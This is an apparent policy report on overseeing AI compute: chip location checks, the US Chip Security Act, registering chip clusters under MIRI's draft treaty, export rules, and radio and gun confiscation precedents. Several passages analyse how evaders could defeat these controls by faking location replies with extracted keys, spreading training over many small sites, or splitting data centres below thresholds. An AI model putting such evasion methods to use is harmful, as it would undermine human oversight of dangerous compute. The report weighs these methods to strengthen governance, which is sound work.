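Delay checks overestimate a chip's distance even when no one is cheating, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, cables take detours, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. A chip 300 km from the landmark might take 5 milliseconds to reply, which would prove only that it was within 750 km. Landmarks therefore have to be fairly close to the data centres they check. A delay check could also easily fail to show which side of a border a chip is on. Hanoi, for example, is less than 150 km from China, and light can make the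 round trip in a millisecond.

An owner can delay a reply but can't speed it up. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is near the landmark, while a slow one may only mean that the network is busy. To fake a quick reply, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's key and use it on another device near the landmark. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by a key. The method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

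Existing Nvidia chips support much of this. The H100's built-in keys can sign the replies, and engineers have demonstrated delay checks on H100s using ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks, according to Transformer. In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described a version that Nvidia had demonstrated privately, an optional software update due first on Blackwell chips. Nvidia was also exploring ways to support the older Hopper and Ampere generations.

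Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer cites a larger IAPS figure of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each. That totals $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, the upper end of which is about the price of 400 H100s.

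The method works only if the chip replies, and a chip can't reply if it is broken, offline, or in a shipping crate or warehouse. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using delay checks as a first filter and following up anomalies with video calls or visits. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, makes a similar case in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. He says that export control officials have no idea which chips to investigate once the chips are overseas, and that even country-level locations would let them set aside those that are very likely where they should be.

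A shorter list of suspect chips helps with export control. Universal oversight needs more, because a chip in an approved building can still be used for something dangerous. The chips that never reply also include any that someone has deliberately hidden.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would legally require such checks in the United States. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, with a matching House bill from Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), which cites the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. By November the Senate had added the act to its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

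Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval negotiators needed to include the act in the final defence package. Congress still had to pass the package before the act could become law. It has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

According to Eastland, the act would make the Commerce Department require some way to track or count exported AI chips. Besides delay checks, a July 2025 draft that the House Rules Committee published allowed regular on-site audits, or certificates from American companies that kept control of the chips.

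The act may do little about chips already in use. In an August 2025 version (House Rules Committee, 2025), which may differ from the final text, the duty applied before a chip's export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Under this wording, the rule would cover a chip already abroad only when it changed hands, and would never cover a chip that stayed in the United States. About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 seems to be in the United States, so most of the existing stock would be outside the law.

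Debate over the act grew sharper in November 2026. American authorities were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, over alleged smuggling to China. Megaspeed said it complied with export rules. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports about his ties to a Megaspeed executive, then returned 11 days later. Cotton and other lawmakers from both parties used the affair to press for the act, according to *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026).

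Much of the argument was about whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could meet the requirements, though the representatives never put this in writing and Nvidia did not confirm it. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which reports the interview, adds that researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology had found that delay checks were the cheapest way to comply. MIT Technology Review also considered these checks the hardest to evade.

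Nvidia then weakened the industry's case itself by announcing on 30 November that it would require some foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying which chips a customer has and where they are. The tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. This shows that tracking is practical for customers who install the software and leave it running, but it is less clear how well it would work against a customer trying to evade it.

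The act would not let anyone switch off a diverted chip. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require operators to have a licence to run advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. These licences would resemble the expiring ones that Petrie and Aarne describe.

### Could a retrofit take one to two years?

The most optimistic estimate for retrofitting comes from MIRI's notes on its draft treaty on superintelligent AI, published on the website If Anyone Builds It. MIRI is optimistic that governments could retrofit old chips in one to two years "if chips are already being tracked", and contrasts this with the CNAS estimate of roughly four years to produce and spread new chips.

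Retrofitting would take one to two years, but it can start only once a secure mechanism exists. The drafters assume that developing one that could resist a capable state trying to cheat undetected would take two to five years, and they know of no significant progress since CNAS published its paper in 2024. Development and retrofitting together would take three to seven years, compared with six to nine for new chips. If work began at the end of 2026, the retrofit would be finished between late 2029 and late 2033. Less secure options might be ready within months.

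Labour does not look like the main obstacle to refitting these machines. About 21 million accelerators went on sale between 2022 and late 2025. At eight to a server, they would fill about 2.6 million servers, which about 1,000 teams of technicians could refit in a working year if each team completed ten a day. Making millions of tamper-proof parts might take longer, and downtime would be expensive, but one to two years is a believable estimate for refitting servers whose location and owner the authorities know.

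The condition that someone already tracks the chips is much harder to meet. The GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covered in November 2026 equal about half a percent of the accelerators sold up to late 2025. This figure understates what companies know, because large cloud firms keep inventories of their own hardware and Nvidia has sales records. A government could demand these records, but they would miss chips that buyers had resold or smuggled. Intelligence agencies can find the largest sites without them.

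Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is only about 3% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by then, but it is enough for about 41,000 clusters of 16 H100s, the size at which the draft treaty would require registration. The owners broke the law or dealt with people who did, so they are unlikely to volunteer for a retrofit.

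American regulators would be unable to change the firmware on Chinese-designed chips even if they knew where every chip was, because the signing keys belong to Chinese companies. A retrofit that covered these chips would need Beijing's agreement. In October 2026, Aqib Zakaria estimated in ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* that the Chinese-designed chips in China amounted to roughly a million H100-equivalents, while stressing that all such figures are hazy.

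The treaty's drafters do not rely on retrofitting in the near term. They think the only feasible option for now, other than destroying the chips, is to move them into monitored facilities.

### Phones, PCs and gaming cards

Phones, PCs and gaming cards get software updates more regularly than many servers, and some have better built-in security. Any retrofit depends on a hardware root of trust, a component that holds keys or checks signatures and that the owner can't easily alter. The table shows in general terms which devices have one and what their owners can do without the maker's help.

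| Device | Hardware root of trust | Updates | What an owner can do without updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent smartphones | Yes, in nearly all | Often automatic, for about two to seven years or more | Run a downloaded model offline |
| Current consoles | Yes, and only approved software runs | Usually required for online play | Play games offline, but not run a model unless the protection fails |
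| PCs that support Windows 11 | Yes, a Trusted Platform Module | Automatic by default | Install another operating system and run a model offline |
| Older PCs | Often none, or one that is switched off | Limited or ended | Run a model offline |
| Nvidia gaming cards since the mid-2010s | Signature checks on firmware, without the attestation service for data-centre chips | Optional drivers, for about ten years | Keep an old driver and run a model offline |

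Consoles are the easiest machines to add oversight to, because an owner who refuses updates soon loses online play. But gaming graphics cards are far more useful for AI, and their makers have less control over them. Gamers install new drivers because new games need them, while somebody running a language model can keep an old driver that works. An update could therefore reach hundreds of millions of cards and still miss the few used for AI.

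Nvidia has tried to restrict how people use gaming cards before. During the shortage of early 2021, when people were buying cards to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, it released the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected mining and roughly halved its speed. In May it added the limiter to newly made versions of several other cards, but not to cards already sold. Within weeks of the RTX 3060's launch, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that partly removed the limiter, and by mid-2022 outside developers had mining software that restored full speed.

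An AI limiter would probably be harder to build than the mining limiter. Mining repeats one known calculation, whereas AI models vary widely and use much of the same arithmetic as other programs. Nvidia's gaming cards also run small AI models to sharpen images in games, so a crude limit would make games look worse. People tried to defeat the mining limiter to earn money, while many of those trying to defeat an AI limiter would probably be ordinary owners who wanted to regain full use of their cards.

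Nvidia has a commercial reason to monitor its gaming cards. O'Gara and colleagues point out that some customers have breached Nvidia's terms of service by connecting large numbers of them for AI training, because the cards cost less than data-centre GPUs. A feature that detected big clusters would protect sales of the expensive chips, but it would not need to identify a person with one card.

Phones are technically easier to reach, but an Indian order to add an app to them met strong resistance in late 2025. India's telecommunications ministry gave manufacturers 90 days to start installing Sanchar Saathi, a government app that helps people trace stolen phones and report fraud, on all new phones. Manufacturers were also told to try to add it through a software update to phones already made and on their way to buyers. Opposition politicians and privacy campaigners objected that the app could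 become a surveillance tool, and the government withdrew the requirement in early December, days after it became public. An AI oversight app would have to monitor what the phone computes, which Sanchar Saathi did not do.

### Privacy and security objections

Nvidia's main public objection is about security. In August 2025 it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them too (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). Hoefer argues in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that tracking would impose major costs on trusted American firms and do little to stop smugglers.

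An oversight feature could disable computers by accident as well as through an attack. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, whose customers had chosen to install its software, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals. A compulsory oversight feature on a billion machines would carry this risk on a much larger scale, and anyone who stole the signing keys could cause the same damage on purpose.

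Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that it does not require kill switches or other mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that rules out reading the bill as requiring them. The group says the act forbids such mechanisms, but under the quoted clause they are only not required. The group is right, however, that a location check is far less intrusive than a kill switch, since it gives the chip's identity and a rough distance without revealing the data the chip is processing.

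Foreign buyers may still distrust it. Chinese regulators have questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, and Transformer reports a worry that tracking could push other countries towards Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. O'Gara and colleagues think exporters might benefit, because governments that could verify where chips were and how owners used them might not need to extend export bans to more countries. But they think governments would need very high confidence before relaxing the existing bans.

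Stronger mechanisms, such as expiring licences, are harder to defend because they are a kind of kill switch. Petrie and Aarne try to limit abuse by making the design public and requiring a minimum number of named parties to approve any new rule. The guarantee processor would also keep private data on the device and release only a certificate. These safeguards could work between governments or large companies that can afford experts to check the design, but most households would have to trust someone else's assessment.

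Certificates that protect privacy also work better for overseeing training than personal use. A regulator can limit training by counting operations, without seeing the data. But a model may need no more computation to give dangerous advice than to help with homework, so counting operations would not distinguish the two. To catch dangerous requests, software on home computers would have to read what people write to their models and what the models answer. It would also make mistakes. If it raised false alarms on one in a thousand of a billion PCs each year, investigators would have to look into a million innocent owners.

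## Registering and consolidating AI chips

Existing chips can't be retrofitted until someone knows where they are. The most detailed plan for finding them is the full version of MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., November 2025). The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks until researchers know how to do so safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and supervised those between 10²² and 10²⁴. To enforce these limits, members would register every sizeable group of AI chips on their territory, including chips sold years earlier, and keep them in buildings open to inspectors.

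The drafters decided against covering only new chips because they think the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They also doubt that voluntary registration would work, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

### What owners would have to register

The draft requires registration of any "covered chip cluster", which is a cluster whose computing speed exceeds 16 H100-equivalents or, since an amendment in April 2026, whose chips have more than 1,280 GB of combined memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers total more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work on a task together over any network.

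Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each would qualify if they were in the same building. A single server with newer chips could reach the limit, since eight of Nvidia's B300s count as about 20 H100-equivalents, so inspectors would have to find single servers as well as server rooms. About 40 of the best gaming cards would also reach it, because the definition of an AI chip can include hardware designed for other uses.

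Private owners could keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it is once inspectors had fitted it with cameras and seals. Owners of clusters below about 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move them into a monitored building and use them remotely. The drafters don't think this is too burdensome, since cloud customers already work this way. The change would be bigger for a hospital or laboratory that bought its own servers to keep its data on the premises.

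Each country would keep a register of its clusters, with locations and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Owners would need permission to move chips, and the coalition would want at least 14 days' notice. Broken and surplus chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction. This would stop retired data-centre chips from being resold to private buyers, at least if the chips were already on the register.

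Because current chips have limited security features, inspectors would at first need continuous physical access. They could also measure power use and network traffic, or rerun a declared job and compare the results. If they couldn't determine what a cluster was doing, its operator would have to switch it off. A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was less strict about such runs. It left approval to a new international agency, whose silence for 30 days would normally have counted as consent.

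### Which clusters states could find

The drafters think data centres with 100,000 H100-equivalents are easy to find and those with 10,000 are probably relatively easy to find too. They call the difficulty "unclear" at 1,000 and say that finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. They expect a limit of 16 H100-equivalents to be challenging to enforce, and chose it partly because lower limits become increasingly infeasible.

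The table shows their estimates of how fast clusters of different sizes could train a model, their registration deadlines, and the methods they rate as very useful to a government searching its own territory.

| Cluster size, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Registration deadline | Most useful methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 | Compulsory reporting, sales records, inspections, satellites, interviews |
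| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 | The same |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 | Compulsory reporting, sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 | Compulsory reporting, inspections, interviews, paying owners, undercover operations, watching the black market |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 | Compulsory reporting, paying owners, undercover operations, watching the black market |
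| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | None | None |

Large clusters are easier to find than small ones because they use so much electricity. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers. Satellites can detect such a site's transmission lines and waste heat. The drafters also suggest inspecting aluminium smelters, which use comparable amounts of power, in case one has been secretly converted. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly what an electric car takes from a home charger, which is too little for a satellite or power company to notice.

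For small clusters, authorities would depend much more on people. Compulsory reporting works if owners obey the law. Sales records show who first bought a chip, but not necessarily who has it now. The drafters also suggest that police pose as buyers or sellers of unregistered chips. This could expose people who are still trading, but would miss an owner who already has enough chips and keeps quiet.

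Foreign inspectors would have a harder job if a government were hiding its own clusters. For clusters of 16, the drafters rate reporting, sales records, black-market monitoring and whistleblowers as very useful for international checks. But a dishonest government could falsify its reports and pressure domestic dealers to alter their records. Inspectors would then have to rely on whistleblowers and on foreign intelligence about the black market. The coalition could also demand to inspect a site once someone suspected it.

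The number of small clusters is unknown. If, for example, a tenth of the 31 million H100-equivalents sold by mid-2026 were in clusters of 50, authorities would have to find about 62,000 clusters. The drafters cite nuclear inspection as a precedent, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors just over 700 declared facilities. The comparison is encouraging for large data centres, since Epoch AI has located nearly half of the world's AI compute without any power to demand records, but much less so for small clusters such as a rack of servers in an office basement.

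### Deadlines

The largest clusters would have the earliest deadlines. On the day the agreement took effect, officials would go to the biggest data centres to stop anyone from removing chips. Authorities would have to find every cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents by day 10 and every cluster above 100 by day 100. Most chips would be registered within days because a few facilities hold so many of them. The first two deadlines are realistic only if governments have already been tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement takes effect, as the plan assumes.

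The draft gives inconsistent deadlines for the smallest clusters. Its binding text requires each country to register and consolidate every covered cluster within 120 days, but the appendix on finding chips allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents. The longer deadline seems more realistic given the drafters' doubts about detection.

It would also leave a gap, because each deadline roughly matches the time the smallest cluster in its group needs to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A cluster of 16 would need the full two years it has to register, but a cluster of 99 has the same deadline and could finish a banned training run in under four months.

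### Why the limit is 16

The limit is meant to be low enough that nobody could finish a banned training run on unregistered chips in a reasonable time, but high enough to avoid affecting ordinary people. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. A few old games consoles would not exceed the limit.

Their figures for training time are correct under their assumptions. If 16 H100s run at half their peak 8-bit speed of 1,980 trillion operations a second, they perform 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP each second:

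10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP takes a hundred times as long as reaching 10²², or two years. The drafters call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. At the 16-bit precision and 30% of peak speed assumed earlier for the H100, the same cluster would need 24 days to reach 10²² FLOP and almost seven years to reach 10²⁴.

However, the draft has a third training limit that doesn't fit this reasoning so well. It bans anyone from using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train a model that already existed when the agreement took effect. The rule is there because people have already downloaded many powerful models, and governments can't realistically stop them from using those models but might stop them from making large modifications. On the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s would reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days, so an unregistered owner could break this rule in that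 time. A limit of 8 would only extend that to about five months.

One objection is that a limit of 16 H100s is needlessly low. The largest known training runs use about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 16 H100s almost 2,000 years at half their 16-bit speed. Training runs of that size have not caused a catastrophe, so on this argument the limit could be about 64 H100s. Even if algorithms became ten times as efficient, 64 H100s would still need about 50 years to match today's largest known runs.

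The drafters reply that most of the disagreement comes from the choice of training limit. Their limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, 1/500 of the compute used in the largest runs. 64 H100s could reach it in six months. They admit that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they chose a figure slightly below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3 to allow for better algorithms.

The objection also underestimates algorithmic progress. At the usual estimate of threefold a year, a tenfold improvement takes about two years, not fifty. After less than six years of such progress, 64 H100s running for a year could match today's largest training runs. A limit of 64 would be defensible if the agreement's restrictions on AI research nearly stopped this progress, but it would offer little protection if they failed.

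The same reasoning suggests that the limit of 16 H100-equivalents may have to fall. The drafters write that if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, so does the size of cluster that governments must monitor. At that rate, the limit would drop to about five after one year and to less than one after three. The drafters acknowledge that it might have to drop to 8 even without such a trend, and 16 is already twice the limit that the book calls clearly safe. Any cut would make the search harder, because governments are least able to find the smallest clusters.

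### The memory limit

The original definition counted only computing speed. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that someone could therefore spread a training run across many sites, each too small to need registration, and exchange the results over the internet. The draft already banned this, but the ban is hard to enforce when inspectors who find one site see only a small, legal group of chips. The drafters chose the limit of 25 gigabits a second partly to prevent such networks, assuming that ordinary internet connections were too slow for training, but methods such as DiLoCo have weakened that assumption.

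A MIRI researcher reviewed published experiments and built a simulator of training across many sites. The simulator uses their results to predict how good a model would be if someone trained it this way on a much larger scale. MIRI then added the limit of 1,280 GB of memory, which it says would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites.

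Memory limits the size of the model that a site can help to train, and some chips have a lot of memory relative to their speed. Under the original definition, an owner could have kept 106 of Nvidia's H20s in one place without registering them. The new memory limit allows only 13. It also affects honest owners of newer chips, who could keep 9 H200s unregistered instead of 16.

The increase in the number of sites probably matters more than the increase in cost, which a determined government could afford. If each site had a one in 10,000 chance of exposing the operation, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 39% with 5,000 sites and 92% with 25,000. MIRI expects such an operation to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and thinks whistleblowers or inspectors would very probably discover it.

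These figures come from a summary that MIRI published before the research report, so they are difficult to check. The simulator also extrapolates to networks far larger than any built so far. If researchers found a better way to train across slow connections, an evader would need fewer sites and the risk of discovery would fall.

### What governments can track today

No government has a register like the one in the draft, but the United States now regulates some chips by how their owners use them. In November 2026 its export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued a rule on renting computing power across borders, which it said was meant to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by using data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most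 advanced chips but appeared able to rent time on them elsewhere, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

The rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips when the seller knows they will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports a rounded figure of 750, and notes that the figure is the same for the H200, although the H200 has far more memory.

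MIRI's draft uses the same unit, and its limit of 16 H100-equivalents equals 253,184 TPP. The American threshold is 47 times higher, or about 758 H100s. Under the draft's assumptions about speed, that many chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days.

Unlike the version of the Chip Security Act described earlier, the new rule can apply to chips that stay where they are. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre needs a licence if it starts using its existing chips to serve Chinese companies above the threshold. Data centres that already provided such a service have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain one.

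Governments would enforce this mostly through paperwork. BIS expects exporters to keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers, and to treat missing information as a warning sign. An operator who lies, or who doesn't know that a customer is acting for someone else, could go unnoticed for a long time. MIRI's draft agreement would put inspectors in data centres for this reason.

BIS also had to deal with the possibility of computing power being split across data centres to stay under the threshold. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, meaning facilities that share resources and balance work between them as a unified whole. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary of the changes, the law firm Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether BIS would count them together,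 and whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers. The rule's wording appears to apply the threshold to each unlinked site separately, so a customer might still be able to rent a lot of computing power from several of them.

Some data may come from disclosure rules. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. That would be a modest national register, though an operator who had bought smuggled chips would have a strong reason to leave them out.

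Smuggling shows how poorly governments track chips now. Scher and colleagues say that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, but give no source. The best public estimate, the Epoch AI one cited earlier, is more careful. Even after years of export restrictions, its 90% interval spans more than a factor of five, from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The draft agreement may be more practical than this suggests. American officials have had to look for smuggled chips from outside China. Under the agreement, the Chinese government would also look for them, using police powers and access to company records. Chinese firms may have hidden their purchases only from American officials.

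But the agreement also depends on each side believing the other's register. If China declared 400,000 smuggled chips, the United States could not tell from current estimates whether that was all of them or only a quarter. If it was a quarter, 1.2 million chips would be undeclared. Satellites could probably find them in a hundred data centres of 12,000 H100s each, but not in 75,000 clusters of 16.

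### Export controls on supercomputers

The United States faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when it restricted exports of powerful computers that could help other countries design weapons. Exporters needed a licence for machines above a set speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). As computers improved, the controls began to cover everyday business machines. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete, although it did not represent the main panel's views. In 1993 the Clinton administration raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS.

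In *Building on the Basics* (1995), Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart looked for a more principled threshold by asking which computers a government could control, as well as which ones foreign weapons designers would find useful. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, they concluded that controlling the spread of machines below 7,000 MTOPS would be too expensive for government and industry. They also concluded that trying to do so would become increasingly ineffective, damage the credibility of export controls and burden the computer industry. Some machines above that level were still worth controlling, because some national security programs needed about 7,000 MTOPS and others 10,000 or more. The study became much of the basis for the export policy changes that President Clinton announced in October 1995.

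This kind of control gets harder as more machines are sold. An official can follow a few dozen supercomputers that one manufacturer installs and services. Cheaper machines pass through many dealers to thousands of buyers, and each one takes about as much effort to trace as a supercomputer. The same is true of AI chips, which is why MIRI, in drafting its agreement, expected a lot of trouble with clusters of 16 chips but none with a data centre of 100,000.

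Buyers could also assemble a fast computer from slower ones. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counts a cluster of easily available workstations or personal computers as a high-performance computer. Export officials therefore faced a problem similar to the one MIRI's memory limit is meant to solve, but the parts were even easier to buy.

Goodman and Wolcott, with Patrick Homer, later tested whether the premises behind the controls still held in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. One premise was that powerful computers have features that allow effective control. When the Commerce Department announced the study, it said the study had found that the technology was evolving "at an astounding rate". Controls made sense only while weapons designers needed a computer faster than any that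 governments could no longer control.

Compute oversight has to meet the same condition, but progress in both algorithms and hardware makes that harder. In the 1990s, officials could raise the threshold as fast computers became common and accept that they had lost control of the slower ones. MIRI's drafters would have to lower their threshold as algorithms improved, while the machines anyone can buy kept getting faster. An ordinary phone today is much faster than a computer rated at 7,000 MTOPS.

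### Machines the plan leaves out

The plan would do little about gaming cards, PCs and phones in private hands. Owners could keep hardware up to the registration limit without reporting it, and governments would monitor sales only of hardware faster than one H100. No gaming card is that fast. The drafters don't expect many H100-class chips to remain unaccounted for once authorities have registered the covered clusters. That is plausible for accelerators, because most are in data centres, but almost all gaming cards are in groups far too small to require registration.

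The drafters deliberately leave out consumer computers. They say it is unclear whether anyone could monitor these machines, and that doing so would certainly not be morally desirable. They also warn that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if algorithms kept improving. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then in about three and a half years a gaming card with a third of an H100's speed could do work that takes 16 H100s today. This is one reason they want to restrict AI research as well as chips.

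Restrictions on research would not affect models people have already downloaded. A cluster just below the limit has enough memory to run DeepSeek-V3 at 8-bit precision with more than 500 GB to spare, and the draft does not restrict running such models. Its authors therefore stress that governments must stop before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by being run. If such a model already existed, they say, governments would also have to control inference, with more invasive measures than any in the draft.

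## Buying back or confiscating privately owned computers

If a government considered consumer computers too dangerous to leave unmonitored and could not retrofit them, it would have to buy or confiscate them. No government seems to have tried this. The closest precedents are wartime orders to surrender radios and peacetime programmes to buy newly banned guns. In most of these cases, owners probably kept at least a fifth of the radios or guns.

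### Steps in a collection

A government would first have to define what it was banning. The obvious measure for graphics cards is memory, and a ban might start at 24 GB. But workshops in China already sell RTX 4090s whose memory they have doubled to 48 GB. New Zealand had the same problem with guns, because fitting a large magazine could turn a legal rifle into a restricted one. The memory threshold would also have to fall as small models improved, so officials would eventually have to collect cards they had told people they could keep.

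The next step is finding the owners. Many countries license gun owners, but owning a graphics card requires no licence. Retailers have sales records, manufacturers have warranty registrations, and online game services can often detect which card a computer contains. These records would identify many owners, but they miss cash purchases and most second-hand sales.

Governments offer payment, threaten penalties or do both, usually with an amnesty during which owners can comply without being prosecuted. New Zealand's gun buy-back shows how much work collection takes. According to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (2020), police held 605 local collection events and accepted guns at 43 dealers' shops. Trained assessors judged each gun's condition to set the payment. A machine press then crushed it in three places, and the police later shredded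 the remains.

Graphics cards would be easier to collect, because they are safe to handle and owners could post them. A card also loses the contents of its memory when the power goes off, so handing one in reveals nothing about what the owner did with it. Laptops and phones store years of private files, which owners would have to erase or trust the government not to look at.

Finally, the police would have to search for computers that owners had not surrendered. Gun buy-backs can do some good without searches, since they work mainly by collecting guns from people willing to comply, but universal compute oversight would depend on searches.

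### Radio confiscations in the Second World War

Like many computers today, radios in the 1940s were common household goods, easy to hide, and owned mostly by people with no wish to harm anyone. The German authorities in the occupied Netherlands wanted to stop people listening to Radio Oranje, a Dutch programme that the BBC broadcast from London. They banned the sale of radios in December 1941, and on 13 May 1943 they ordered the public to hand in their sets.

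The Germans confiscated 840,000 of the 1.2 million Dutch radio sets, according to *Beschlagnahmung Radiogeräte*, a page on a website about Curt Bloch, a writer who hid from the Nazis in the Netherlands. That leaves 360,000 sets, or 30%, in hiding. A Dutch site about the war, tweedewereldoorlog.nl, gives a similar figure of about 800,000 surrendered. Neither site explains how the sets were counted, so the 30% could be far off.

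Crypto Museum, which documents the history of secret communications, reports that anyone caught with a radio risked a high fine or death. Many families appeared to comply by handing in one set but kept another. Sparks, in *YOUR RADIO OR YOUR LIFE*, describes an architect in the village of Oirschot who did not intend to give up his Philips radio. Philips employees and other radio enthusiasts also built small receivers from secretly obtained parts and hid them in cigar boxes, biscuit tins and picture frames.

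The Germans did search for hidden radios. *NAZI POLICE RAIDS* (1943), an August report in New Zealand's Wanganui Chronicle, described raids on a small part of the population of Dutch cities that led to many arrests for hiding radios and people. It also repeated a claim from Dutch broadcasts that Germany could never bring in enough police to enforce its orders. The claim was wartime propaganda, but it is credible because finding 360,000 small objects means searching a large share of a country's homes.

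In Norway, the German occupiers began confiscating radios in August 1941, except those belonging to members of Quisling's collaborationist party. Reliable totals are hard to find. The Ashburton Guardian's *UNREST IN NORWAY* (1941) gives only a forecast, that the Germans would seize more than 100,000 sets. In October 1942, the German commissioner Josef Terboven announced the death penalty for listening to illegal radios, which he would have had little reason to do if the confiscation had worked.

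Something similar happened on a smaller scale in Jersey, where islanders surrendered several thousand radios after an order in June 1942, but theislandwiki's *Radio use during the German Occupation* says that a significant number took the risk of keeping theirs.

The Soviet Union confiscated its own citizens' radios for the whole war. From October 1941, people could use wireless sets only for collective listening in the presence of "responsible" comrades, according to The World War II Multimedia Database's *World War II Radio in the Soviet Union*. The page does not give the number of sets surrendered or hidden. Unlike the German authorities, the Soviet state still wanted people to listen and offered them a supervised way to do it. A government that collected graphics cards could likewise offer owners time on monitored machines in a data centre, which would at least give honest owners less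 reason to keep their cards.

### Gun buy-backs in Australia and New Zealand

Gun buy-backs run by elected governments provide better data than the radio confiscations. In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Australia's federal and state governments responded by agreeing to ban certain types of gun, buy them back and introduce new rules on licensing, registration and storage (Reuter and Mouzos 2003, *Australia*). Each state ran its own collection during a 12-month amnesty. The federal government provided the money, which, according to the national auditor, ANAO, included compensation for dealers who lost business.

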